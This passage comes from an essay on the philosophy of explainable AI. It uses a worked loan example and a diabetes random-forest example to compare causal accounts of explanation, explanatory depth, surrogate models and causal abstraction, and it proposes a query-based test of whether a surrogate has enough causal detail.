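Intervening only on the entries divides the blame equally between salary and balance. Following the causal graph puts most of it on salary, because a low salary also lowers the balance. Of the 43,750 points attributed to salary, 25,000 are its direct effect on the score and 18,750 pass through the balance. Her balance gets little of the blame because, although it is 5,000 below the average for all applicants, it is 2,500 above what people on her salary usually have.

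The equal split suits an auditor who asks what the software did with the entries on the form. The unequal split suits a borrower who asks which of her circumstances lowered her score, directly or through their consequences. Heskes and colleagues object that interventions on the entries alone ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, and that people don't assign causes in this way. The objection is fair if the question is about circumstances. But if a bank's software read only balances, their method would still assign part of the score to salary, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the software used salary.

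Both methods avoid an error that comes from relying on correlation. Suppose the season affects both temperature and hotel occupancy, and a model predicts occupancy from the season alone. A method that relies on correlation would infer the season from the temperature and give temperature some credit for the prediction. Both kinds of intervention give it no credit, because the model ignores temperature and changing the temperature would not change the season.

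Passing effects along the graph requires somebody to supply the graph and then choose whether to always reveal causes before their effects. If they do, the borrower's salary contributes −62,500 and her balance +12,500. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on context.

### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of structural causal models, sorts questions into three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, uses them to organise explainable AI. The lead author of the recourse paper, he assigns two questions to each level:

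- **Observation:** what explains the distribution of the data, and what factors generate it?
- **Intervention:** how does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
- **Counterfactual:** why did the model make this decision, and why would it differ if the input had been different?

The question of what generates the data fits poorly at the level of observation, because observation alone may not answer it. Karimi notes that several causal graphs can fit the same observations.

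He also separates the causal model of the world from the causal model of the software. Why most successful applicants are male is a question about the world, while questions about a network's architecture are about the software. Pearl's levels apply to both models, as the loan example shows.

| Level | The bank's software | The applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Which balances go with approval in the records? | Which balances go with which salaries? |
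| Intervention | How many applications would pass if every balance entry rose by 5,000? | How far would balances rise if every salary rose by 10,000? |
| Counterfactual | Would this application have passed with a balance entry of 30,000? | What balance would this applicant have had on a salary of 85,000? |

An analyst can test how the software would respond to a higher salary by changing that entry and running the program again, but no one can observe what would have happened in the applicant's life if they had actually earned more.

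Karimi offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to all six questions. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one question, and Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model, so the result is almost true by definition. He presents the true model as an ideal to approximate. It would also have to include the software, since an equation for savings does not describe how the bank decides.

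Few people ask all six questions, so the proof doesn't show that any particular person needs the whole model. Karimi agrees that the causal grounding an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective. He allows that correlations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, but not to decide how to intervene. This sets a clearer limit on Páez's tolerance for spurious correlations than Páez sets himself.

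### Does a neural network contain causes?

Páez doubts that causal language applies to networks. He objects to how Erasmus and his co-authors use Wesley Salmon's theory, in which a causal process can transmit a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time. Under this theory, a moving ball is a causal process but a moving shadow is not. The nodes of a network pass numbers to each other, so Páez calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical". He accepts that the computer's circuits are causal, but he sees no way to match events in the circuits to steps in the calculation, and he cites Durán's argument that each run involves different physical elements.

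Buijsman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, in the same volume. Training fits a mathematical function to data, and he thinks explanations should help people understand that function. He also regards software as an abstract specification, distinct from any computer that runs it, because a bug or a hardware fault can make a particular run depart from the specification.

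Buijsman nevertheless keeps most of the tools of causal explanation. A system's output depends on its input, and the function it computes depends on its training data. When facial recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin, developers traced the problem to training sets made up mainly of lighter-skinned faces. More representative data reduced the gap. He calls these relations counterfactual dependence rather than causation. He admits that counterfactuals are awkward in mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, but notes that the easiest way to see what a program would do with a different input is to run it on that input.

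Interventionists see no need for a separate category. On James Woodward's account, roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on it would change the other, whether or not anything transmits a mark. Karimi likewise treats a network's layers and outputs as variables in a structural causal model. Suppose the bank's program computes T := 5B and then adds S. If an engineer paused the program and overwrote T with 150,000, the borrower's score would rise to 225,000, but overwriting the score would not change T. The running program therefore has a direction that an ordinary equation lacks, and Buijsman himself explains this asymmetry by the link between software and the machines that run it.

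Páez concedes that a theory like Woodward's would suit machine learning better than Salmon's. In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, Durán examines two attempts to apply such a theory, one by Watson and Floridi and one from Buijsman's earlier work. He credits both with progress in explaining how an algorithm generates an output but finds them inadequate for answering why-questions.

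An explanation can be "causal enough" for recourse while relying on very little of the interventionist reply. The borrower has to know that a raise would increase her savings, which is a claim about her life, and that a different application would get a different answer. Buijsman accepts the dependence behind the second claim but uses another name for it.

A strict demand for physical marks would also rule out more than Páez intends. A bank balance is a number in a computer. If numbers cannot be causes or effects, a salary cannot affect a balance, and the causal knowledge that recourse requires would not exist. If physical events in the payroll system are enough to connect the salary to the balance, then physical events in the hardware are enough to connect a network's layers.

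The interventionist reply matters more for a surrogate that displays a network's inner steps. The surrogate's builder claims that changing a particular inner state would change the output in a particular way. Engineers can test this claim by changing that state, even if philosophers never agree on whether to call the state a cause.

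## Does more causal detail make a better explanation?

An engineer who tests a network's inner states one by one could keep adding causal steps to a surrogate model for years. Philosophers of science have several theories about when adding steps makes an explanation deeper, and one case is enough to compare them.

Imagine three surrogate trees for the diabetes forest, with 3, 10 and 100 splits, which sort patients into 4, 11 and 101 groups. The extraction algorithm adds splits one at a time, so if all three trees come from the same samples, each larger tree contains the smaller ones. Suppose the first three splits use age, cholesterol and smoking, the next seven use particular diagnoses such as the nail infection, and the last ninety divide the groups further by prescriptions, rarer diagnoses and narrow bands of age. Suppose also that the larger trees match the forest more often. The trees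 are meant to explain why the forest classifies patients as it does, not why patients become ill. The philosophers did not discuss these trees, so the verdicts below apply their criteria to a new case.

### Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

According to Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, an explanation consists of the values of some variables X₁, …, Xₙ and a generalization Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), which together imply the outcome. The generalization is explanatory only if it would still hold under at least one intervention that changes the outcome. If it meets this condition, the explanation is deeper when the generalization holds under a wider range of changes.

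Their example is an equation that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertilizer it receives. The equation explains the height if it correctly predicts the effect of a little more water. But the explanation is shallow, because the equation fails if somebody gives the plant much of the season's water on the last day. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would still hold under that change, and a theory of the plant's physiology would hold under many more.

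Hitchcock and Woodward describe seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. They consider turning a background condition into a variable the most fundamental. Galileo's law of free fall works near the earth's surface but fails on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they hold in both places.

By this standard, the 3-split tree gives the shallowest explanation. It treats at least 381 of the forest's 384 features as background, so it goes wrong whenever one of them changes the forest's output. Each further split that matches the forest's behaviour makes another dependence explicit, so the 100-split tree gives a deeper explanation. But Hitchcock and Woodward also require a generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered points. A split that reflects an accident of sampling could fail this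 requirement, and some of the hundred probably would, given how many nodes changed when Bastani and colleagues repeated their extraction.

Detail can also mean more steps between cause and effect. The philosopher David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that filling in the chain improves an explanation, but they treat this as separate from the range of changes under which the explanation still holds. Even the 100-split tree adds no such steps, because it doesn't show how the votes inside the forest produce a verdict. Kinney's *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* starts from two common premises. Other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful if it cites more of the full causal history, and if the causes it cites make the effect easier to predict. Kinney proves that only one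 family of measures of explanatory power satisfies both.

None of this sets an upper limit on detail. A complete copy of the forest would be a deeper explanation than any tree, but hardly anyone could learn from it.

### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens's account limits how much causal detail an explanation should include. He begins with a detailed causal account of an event and removes whatever is not needed to account for it. As Páez explains, Strevens thinks that some factors matter to how an event came about but not to why it did, and that an explanation can omit or distort them.

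Suppose the forest classifies a 62-year-old smoker with high cholesterol as high risk. If the 100-split tree is balanced, her path through it has six or seven questions. If the forest classifies everyone over 50 who smokes and has high cholesterol as high risk, whatever else is in their records, then those three conditions explain her classification, and the other questions on her path are irrelevant to it. Another patient's classification might depend on all seven questions. An explanation of how the forest treats patients in general has to keep every split that changes anyone's classification, which might be most of the hundred. Strevens's method therefore doesn't select one of the three trees until somebody has decided what needs explaining.

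Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, criticises Woodward's measure of depth on related grounds. He would measure an explanation's depth by the range of circumstances it shows would leave the outcome unchanged. The three conditions do very well on this measure, because the smoker can learn from them that nothing else in her record could have prevented the verdict.

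Carl Craver and David Kaplan, who write about mechanisms in neuroscience, argue that more detail is better only when the detail is relevant. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applies Craver's work to AI and argues that counting causes is a poor way to judge an explanation, because a cause is relevant only if it makes a difference to the contrast someone has asked about. The movement of electrons in a processor implements a program, but describing that movement need not improve an explanation of what the program does.

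The contrast can change which tree explains best. If the smoker asks why the forest classifies her as high risk rather than low risk, her age, cholesterol and smoking are all relevant. If she asks why it classifies her as high risk this year when it did not last year, only entries that have changed since then can be relevant, and there may be just one. If a regulator asks what separates all high-risk patients from all low-risk ones, every split that tracks the forest is relevant, and the 100-split tree is best.

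### Choosing the right variables

*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) adapts Woodward's account of explanation to AI. It defines an explanation of an output as a generalization that matches the system, within a chosen margin, on the actual input and on at least one input that produces a different output. The causes in such an explanation are causes of the output, so if a program calculates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the shadow explains the program's answer but not the pole's height.

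Buijsman recognizes that the system's own function would satisfy this definition perfectly and still make a poor explanation. Part of his solution is to choose better variables. He borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet object, "because it was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red. Suppose "stimulating" means red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the brain. "Because it was stimulating" then covers even more cases, but it is a worse explanation because most of that list is irrelevant to this peck. Buijsman therefore wants variables that are as abstract as possible while staying specific to the case.

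This gives a reason to prefer the 10-split tree to the 100-split one. A single question about being over 50 is better than a dozen narrow age bands that all lead to the same verdict. Diagnoses are harder to combine because a patient can have several at once. Replacing nail infection and similar minor diagnoses with "has any of these" would shorten the tree and make its pattern clearer, but the combined variable would fail Buijsman's test for the same reason that "stimulating" does. The infection is the more specific explanation for a patient who has one, while the combined variable is more useful to somebody studying the whole forest because it shows the pattern the physician noticed.

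Buijsman also values accuracy and breadth. Here he follows Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), who argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that talk of "stable" generalizations treats two different virtues as one. One of his examples assumes that only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is then less accurate than "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease", although both give the right answer for a patient with too much of the low-density kind. A cholesterol split in the diabetes tree could have the same weakness if the forest distinguishes between kinds of cholesterol.

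Buijsman uses "breadth" partly to mean that one explanation can apply to several systems. One image classifier recognised a fish called a tench by the fingers of the people holding it, because an irrelevant feature correlated strongly with the right answer in the training data. The same explanation applies to a hiring system that might reject women. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that this kind of generality adds depth. In their view, an account of a neural circuit found in snails and humans is no deeper for that reason than an account of a circuit found in one species of snail. They seem right about a patient who asks about a single forest model. But Buijsman's explanation of the classifier would count as deep even if it applied to no other system, because it treats the training data as a variable rather than a background condition. A developer can then see what would happen if she added photographs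 of tench without fingers.

Buijsman concludes that a smaller decision tree might explain more than a larger, somewhat more accurate one. He doesn't say how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in abstraction or breadth, so his account gives reasons for preferring 10 splits to 100 but not for stopping at 10.

### Does ease of grasp count?

All these philosophers would leave out a detail that makes no difference to the question. They disagree about whether to include relevant details that are too much for the reader to take in.

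Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting explanatory power*, list five virtues of an explanation, which are partly independent and often conflict:

- non-sensitivity, or robustness when background conditions change
- precision about what is being explained
- factual accuracy
- integration with other knowledge
- cognitive salience, or how easily people can follow the explanation and use it.

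The 100-split tree is the most accurate, the 3-split tree is the most salient, and the 10-split tree is a compromise. The list of virtues doesn't rank the trees overall, since that would require weighting the virtues. Salience is on the list because, on the inferential account of understanding, people gain less understanding from an explanation they can't follow.

For Hitchcock and Woodward, the depth of an explanation doesn't depend on the reader. For Strevens and Craver, it doesn't depend on the reader once someone has fixed the question. Buijsman grants that salience may matter but leaves it out because it is hard to define without strong empirical evidence. Saatsi's *Explanatory Power* (2022) distinguishes a factive dimension of explanatory power, which is how an explanation relates to reality, from a pragmatic dimension, which is how it relates to the people who use it.

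How far the level of detail can vary between stakeholders depends on whether ease of understanding is part of an explanation's quality. On every account, people who ask different questions may need different trees. When a patient and a statistician ask exactly the same question, a different tree may be best for the patient, but only if ease of understanding is part of quality. If it is a separate, practical matter, the same tree is the best explanation for both, and the patient needs help understanding it or has to accept a worse explanation.

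Suppose the 3-split tree gives the forest's answer to 80% of what-if questions and the 100-split tree to 95%. Suppose also that the patient reads the small tree correctly 98% of the time and the large one 70% of the time, and that misreading a tree always reverses its answer. If her misreadings are unrelated to the trees' errors, she will answer about 79% of the questions correctly with the small tree and 68% with the large one. A statistician who reads both trees correctly 98% of the time will answer about 79% correctly with the small tree and 93% with the large one.

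By the inferential test that Páez adopts, the patient understands the forest better with the small tree. His view that depth should vary with what users can take in therefore needs something like Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's position. But the small tree still gives the wrong answer to a fifth of the questions. The patient's limits are a good reason to give her that tree, but they don't show that its omissions are harmless.

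### Are simplified surrogates false explanations?

Rudin argues that a completely faithful surrogate would equal its target, so people could use it instead of the target. Any less faithful surrogate gives some false explanations, and a patient can't tell whether the one she gets is false. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends starting with a model that people can read.

In some fields, simpler models lose little accuracy. Páez describes work by Jung and colleagues on pretrial release, based on 165,000 cases. A rule that used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. In the diabetes study, however, the extracted tree predicted less well than the forest. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees with Rudin's advice where simple models are about as accurate as complex ones,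 but notes that many developers think deep networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

The advice also doesn't help someone like the refused borrower much, since they didn't choose the bank's system. And a readable model isn't always causal enough, as the bank's approval rule showed.

Fleisher defends surrogates against the rationalization objection. As he reconstructs it, a surrogate computes a different function from its target and sometimes gives different outputs, and a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that these prevent understanding, because good scientific models have them too. For example, biologists use a game to explain how vampire bats could evolve to share blood with bats that have failed to find any. In the game, two bats repeatedly choose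 whether to share, and the model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real population is like that, but the assumptions remove other influences, so the model can show how sharing can benefit the sharer in the long run.

According to Fleisher, such idealizations make a model simpler, show which factors make no difference, and isolate one causal pattern by leaving out others that do make a difference. He argues that LIME, a method for explaining single predictions, has all three benefits. It replaces a network with a weighted sum, gives some features no weight, and focuses on small changes to the input. In one case, it showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

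Flagging and isolating are hard to combine, however. The reader of a LIME explanation can't tell whether a feature with no weight is irrelevant or matters but was set aside. Knoks and Raleigh's point about simplifying networks also applies here, since nobody knows in advance when a feature missing from the 3-split tree will matter. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same prediction and that some methods can be manipulated, so successful uses may be rare at present. He argues only that they are possible in principle.

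The word "rationalization" also suggests that a surrogate should reveal a system's reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* rejects this because a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. It considers causal explanations a better model for explainable AI methods. On that view, a tree that shows what the forest's output depends on need not give the forest's reasons.

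In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan proposes a way to separate useful idealizations from deceptive ones. She agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, and says researchers should evaluate whether the distortions a method introduces can form part of a successful idealization for its purpose. She judges that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fall short, though she suggests remedies. The 3-split tree might pass Sullivan's test for a patient who wants to know the main influences on her classification and knows there are others, but it would deceive an auditor who took a feature's absence as proof that the forest ignores it. Someone still has to decide how much distortion is acceptable for each purpose.

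Páez also defends surrogates, but he denies that they are idealizations of either standard kind. Galilean idealizations are distortions that make a problem tractable, and scientists expect to remove them as their methods improve. Nobody plans to do this with a surrogate tree, because restoring all the missing detail would turn it into the forest it was meant to explain. Aristotelian idealizations, which include Strevens's, keep only the true causes that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates can't meet this condition, because there are many equally accurate ones that use different features, with no ground truth for choosing among them. He concludes that their value lies in what they help people do, which leaves open how wrong a surrogate can be before it stops helping.

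His argument against the Galilean reading is convincing, but his argument against the Aristotelian reading applies only to surrogates that people choose for their accuracy alone. As with the bank's model, the forest is the ground truth about its own behaviour, so each split in a surrogate tree can be tested against it. A tree that passed all these tests and left out nothing that mattered to the question would come close to an Aristotelian idealization of the forest.

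## How could one test whether a surrogate has enough causal detail?

One way is to list the questions a person wants to answer with the surrogate, find the correct answers, and count how many the surrogate gets wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the statistics of explaining neural networks, provides a framework for this. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model that somebody fits to a system in order to answer causal questions about it. To judge the surrogate, one has to specify:

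- the questions, with a weight for each that reflects how much it matters (the weights add up to 1, and the paper calls this distribution μ)
- the kinds of surrogate allowed, such as trees with at most ten splits
- a measure D of how wrong an answer is.

The expected error of a surrogate e is then

L(e) = Σ μ(q) × D(correct answer to q, e's answer to q),

where the sum runs over all the questions q. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. L(e) is then the share of wrong answers, with each question counted according to its weight.

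This suggests defining a surrogate as causal enough for a stakeholder if its expected error, under that stakeholder's weights, is below a tolerance stated in advance. The definition is a reconstruction, not Páez's own proposal, although the paper cites his work as an example of the pragmatic approach it favours. In his paper on toy models, Páez leaves it to user studies to determine when a tree is too large to count as simple. The definition addresses when a tree is too small.

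### Three surrogates for one loan

The refused borrower earns 75,000 and has a balance of 25,000, which is 30% of her salary plus 2,500. The bank's rule is S + 5B ≥ 225,000. Suppose three surrogates are on offer:

- Surrogate A approves anyone with a salary of at least 90,000.
- Surrogate B uses the bank's own rule but treats salary and balance as independent.
- Surrogate C uses the bank's rule and adds the dependence of balance on salary.

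People might ask what happens to her file as it stands, if someone changes the balance entry to 31,000, or if she gets a raise of 12,000. The raise would bring her salary to 87,000 and her balance to 28,600, so her score would be 87,000 + 5 × 28,600 = 230,000.

| Question | Correct answer | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file as it stands | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
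| Balance entry changed to 31,000 | Approved | Refused | Approved | Approved |
| Raise of 12,000 | Approved | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Right answers | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Surrogate B gets the raise wrong because it leaves her balance at 25,000, which gives a score of only 212,000.

A clerk who only needs to know the decision on the current file gives that question all the weight. Surrogate A then has an expected error of zero, so it has enough causal detail for the clerk. An auditor who also wants to know how the software would respond to a different balance might give each question a weight of 0.5. Surrogate A's expected error is then 0.5, so the auditor needs surrogate B. The applicant who asks about a raise needs surrogate C, because A and B give her the wrong answer.

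Ordinary fidelity is the special case in which all the weight falls on unaltered files. It measures what the clerk needs, so a high score is only weak evidence that a surrogate will help the applicant.

*Dead Salmons* applies its framework to a network's own computation, where an engineer can make any intervention and observe the result. But the question about the raise also concerns the applicant's finances. Its "correct answer" comes from the equation for her savings, so the test is only as accurate as that equation.

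Páez's "context" could mean what a user needs to find out or how much she can take in. The framework also separates these, using the first to set the weights and the second to decide which surrogates to allow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends considering how much users can take in when choosing the allowed surrogates, since studies suggest that people can mentally run a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts.

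These two demands can conflict. Suppose the applicant can only manage a tree with one split and asks all three questions. A tree that splits on salary gives the same verdict on the current file and on the file with a different balance, although the correct verdicts differ. A tree that splits on balance gives the same verdict before and after the raise, because it doesn't show that her balance would change. Every one-split tree therefore gets at least one answer wrong, so its expected error is at least one third if the questions are weighted equally. The paper calls the lowest error that any allowed surrogate can achieve the residual risk. If this is above the tolerance, no surrogate she can manage has enough causal detail, and she needs either a more complicated one or help from someone who can read it.

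Readers can misinterpret even a surrogate with no errors. The test scores the surrogate's answers rather than the conclusions readers draw from them, and the paper says its framework is not meant for usability studies.

### More detail can give a worse answer

The choice of D can change which surrogate does best. The applicant may care more about how large a raise she needs than about one particular raise. The correct figure is 10,000. Surrogate A gives 15,000 because its threshold is 90,000, and Surrogate B gives 25,000 because it does not account for the extra savings.

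If D is the error in dollars, surrogate A is off by 5,000 and surrogate B by 15,000. Yet surrogate B contains the bank's exact rule and shows how both features affect the decision, while surrogate A has one made-up threshold and omits the balance. Adding true causal detail about the software has made the answer to the applicant's question worse, because the detail about her savings is still missing. Causal detail therefore can't be measured on a single scale with a point that counts as "enough".

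Averaging can also hide serious errors. Suppose a loan officer uses a surrogate to answer all customers' questions, and 90% of the questions are about files as they stand, 8% about a changed entry and 2% about raises. If the answers follow the pattern in the table, surrogate B has an expected error of 2%. It would pass with a tolerance of 5%, even though it gives the wrong answer to everyone who asks about a raise.

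### When a simpler model agrees with a detailed one

In the examples so far, the surrogates and the system represent an applicant with much the same variables. Most surrogates have fewer variables than their targets, or different ones, so comparing them requires translating between their variables. The theory of causal abstraction specifies what a good translation has to preserve.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start with a detailed causal model, a simpler one, and two translations. One translation turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler model, and the other does the same for interventions. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if two procedures always give the same probabilities:

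1. Intervene in the detailed model, let the effects follow, and translate the result.
2. Translate the intervention, and carry it out in the simpler model.

They also require that if one intervention extends another in the detailed model, the translation of the first extends the translation of the second. Someone who has worked out the effect of a raise can then consider a raise together with a deposit.

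In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a stricter definition, because they found that exact transformations allowed too much. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, restate it. Leaving out some conditions on the translations, it requires

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

M_L is the detailed ("low-level") model, M_H is the simpler ("high-level") model, u is the background conditions, and i is an intervention. The functions τ, τ_U and ω translate states, background conditions and interventions, respectively. The two sides must match in every individual case, not only in their probabilities.

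The loan shows how much a simpler model can leave out. Substituting the savings equation into the bank's rule gives a score of

S + 5(0.3S + U) = 2.5S + 5U,

so the bank approves an applicant whose salary is at least 90,000 − 2U. This applicant's U is 2,500, and her threshold is 85,000. A one-line surrogate that approves her at a salary of 85,000 or more therefore gives the right answer for every raise she might get. It doesn't mention her balance, because the effect of her savings is already in the threshold. If she only asks about raises, she can use this instead of surrogate C.

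Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a model without feedback loops, removing any variable that no allowed intervention directly changes does not affect how the remaining variables respond. But if the applicant asks about a deposit, the surrogate must include the balance. The one-line surrogate would still refuse her after a deposit of 5,000, although the bank would approve her. Exactness therefore depends on which interventions are allowed, which makes precise the idea that a surrogate's depth should depend on its purpose.

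The calculation also shows that surrogate A fails the applicant only because it ignores the 2,500 she has from other sources. Its threshold of 90,000 is exactly right for questions about the salary of someone whose U is zero.

Combining variables is riskier than removing them. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how some studies found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a kind that was thought to be protective (HDL). A diet could raise the total by raising either one, so the effect on heart disease depended on which kind the diet raised. A surrogate with one variable for total cholesterol could not answer what-if questions about changing it, even if it predicted accurately who would become ill.

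Combining variables is sometimes harmless. Rubenstein and colleagues show that in a linear model where several causes influence several effects, the causes can be replaced with their average and the effects with theirs, provided each cause has the same total influence on the effects. Before merging features, a surrogate's builder could similarly check whether it matters which of them changes.

### Approximate agreement

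Few surrogates or scientific models are exact. Beckers and colleagues use the example of El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and others had earlier used wind speeds and sea temperatures over a grid of locations to learn a much simpler model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The simple model was informative about how the winds affect the sea, but its predictions only approximated those of the detailed model.

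Beckers and colleagues measure the gap between the two sides of the equation. In the simplest version, they take the largest gap across all interventions and background conditions. If it is at most α, the simpler model is an approximate abstraction with error α. An exact abstraction has an error of zero.

The consumer group that published the bank's rule put savings at 25% of any extra salary rather than 30%, so each extra dollar appears to add 2.25 points to the score instead of 2.5. For raises of up to 20,000, the predicted score is off by at most 5,000 points. Surrogate B implies only 1 point per dollar, so its prediction can be off by up to 30,000 points for the same raises. Both are wrong about savings, but only the consumer group's version is accurate enough to be useful.

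One common method of comparing causal graphs counts the arrows on which they disagree. Surrogate B lacks only the arrow from salary to balance, and the count doesn't show how much that omission matters. Another method counts the pairs of variables for which two models disagree about the effect of an intervention. It would give surrogate B and the consumer group's model the same count, because both are wrong about how salary affects the balance and the score. Beckers and colleagues prefer to measure how far apart the models' predictions are, and the example supports this approach.

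They also suggest averaging errors over background conditions but judging a model by its worst intervention, or calculating the probability of an error above a certain size. These measures would catch the problem with the loan officer's surrogate. Surrogate B's error was 2% averaged over all questions, but 100% on questions about raises. An applicant acting on one answer gains nothing from accurate answers to other people's questions, so for decisions like hers, the error on the worst kind of question seems a better guide than the average error.

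Judging a surrogate by its worst case can also be too strict. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Nobody means this when they set a thermostat, so a simple model of the room shouldn't fail because of it. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow each way of carrying out an intervention to be weighted by its likelihood. Similarly, a raise from a promotion might increase the applicant's savings by 30% of the raise, while a raise from moving to a better-paid job in an expensive city might not increase them at all. If both are common, a surrogate that treats both as a "raise" may need to distinguish between them.

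### What the user already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to what a person knows. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, someone asks why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If she knows he worked with asbestos for years but not that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation is the causal connection. If she knows the connection but not his job, the explanation is his job.

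Their basic definition assumes that the person knows the causal model but is unsure which situation she is in. A fact X = x explains an event for her if:

1. The event happens in every situation she considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
3. No smaller part of X = x would meet the second condition.
4. X = x is true in some of the situations she considers possible and false in others.

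A sufficient cause is, roughly, a fact that can bring about the event by itself and without which the event would not have happened, perhaps with certain other variables held at chosen values. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) restates a revised version from 2016, in which at least one part of the explanation must belong to a cause, which can include other facts.

The fourth condition makes the content of an explanation depend on what its user already knows. An applicant's salary may explain her refusal to a loan officer who knows the bank's rule but hasn't opened her file. The applicant already knows her salary but not the rule, so her salary can't explain the refusal to her. For people like her, Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include parts of a causal model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a way to cover ignorance of the facts and ignorance of the model with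 one definition, by adding a background variable whose value determines which model is correct.

The query test should therefore assess the surrogate together with what its user knows. Suppose the applicant knows that she saves 30% of whatever she earns. She can then enter a salary of 87,000 and a balance of 28,600 into surrogate B and find that the bank would approve her. Surrogate B has enough causal detail for her when she can supply the missing causal information, but not when it has to supply all of it. Páez's two texts differ on whether the user or the surrogate should supply the causal knowledge, but the answer can vary from one user to another.

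Halpern and Pearl also allow for good but incomplete explanations. If someone asks why Victoria is tanned, "she went to the Canary Islands" is only a partial explanation, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the person asking thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given that Victoria went there and is tanned, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9. A stakeholder could set a minimum goodness, much as she could set a tolerance for errors.

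Under their definition, as they point out, naming an unknown influence can produce an explanation where there was none. People have introduced gods for this purpose, and doctors name clusters of symptoms. An analyst could similarly call the applicant's U "thrift" and add it to a surrogate, which would then appear to have more causal detail. The query test offers some protection, because the label lowers the expected error only if it improves the answer to some question.

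### Who chooses the weights and the tolerance?

No calculation can determine which questions matter. Beckers and colleagues imagine two researchers who study the same five variables. One doesn't need to predict gender and gives errors about it a weight of zero, while the other cares about gender but not height. The same model could be a good approximation for one researcher and a bad one for the other, so Beckers and colleagues leave the measure of distance open.

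*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view. It acknowledges that someone could choose the questions, the allowed surrogates and the measure of error to favour a particular explanation, so it would require people to report these choices. Once they have done so, which surrogate has the lowest error is a factual matter.

Reporting the weights helps, but it doesn't protect people who have no say in choosing them. A bank could put all the weight on unchanged applicant files, correctly report that surrogate A makes almost no errors on them, and then give that surrogate to applicants who want to know how to get a loan. Measuring one quantity and making a claim about another is one of the common failures the paper lists.

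Weights based on how often people ask a question can also be unfair. Few customers may ask what would happen if they stopped working to care for a relative, but the answer could matter a great deal to those who do. Researchers can measure which questions people ask, but how much each should count is a value judgment.

Setting the tolerance involves similar judgements. An applicant who wrongly expects approval may change jobs for a raise that doesn't get her the loan, while one who wrongly expects refusal may give up on a loan she could have had. In the example, surrogates A and B make only the second kind of error. If one kind does more harm than the other, D should give it more weight, and somebody has to decide how much more.

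### Several surrogates can pass the same test

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases in which very different models fit the same data about equally well. Because of this effect, passing a test doesn't show that a surrogate is the only good one.

Surrogate C and the one-line rule with a threshold of 85,000 both make no errors on the applicant's questions about raises, but they differ on whether a deposit could get her the loan. If she only cares about raises, she can choose whichever is easier to read. But she might treat the one-line rule as an account of how the bank decides and wrongly conclude that her balance is irrelevant.

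The same problem affects explanations of a network's inner workings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (parts of a network that can reproduce its behaviour without the rest) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match a network's responses to interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. In statistical terms, the explanations were not identifiable, meaning the evidence did not single one out. The networks were tiny, but larger ones have far more candidate explanations and seem unlikely to have fewer that fit the evidence.

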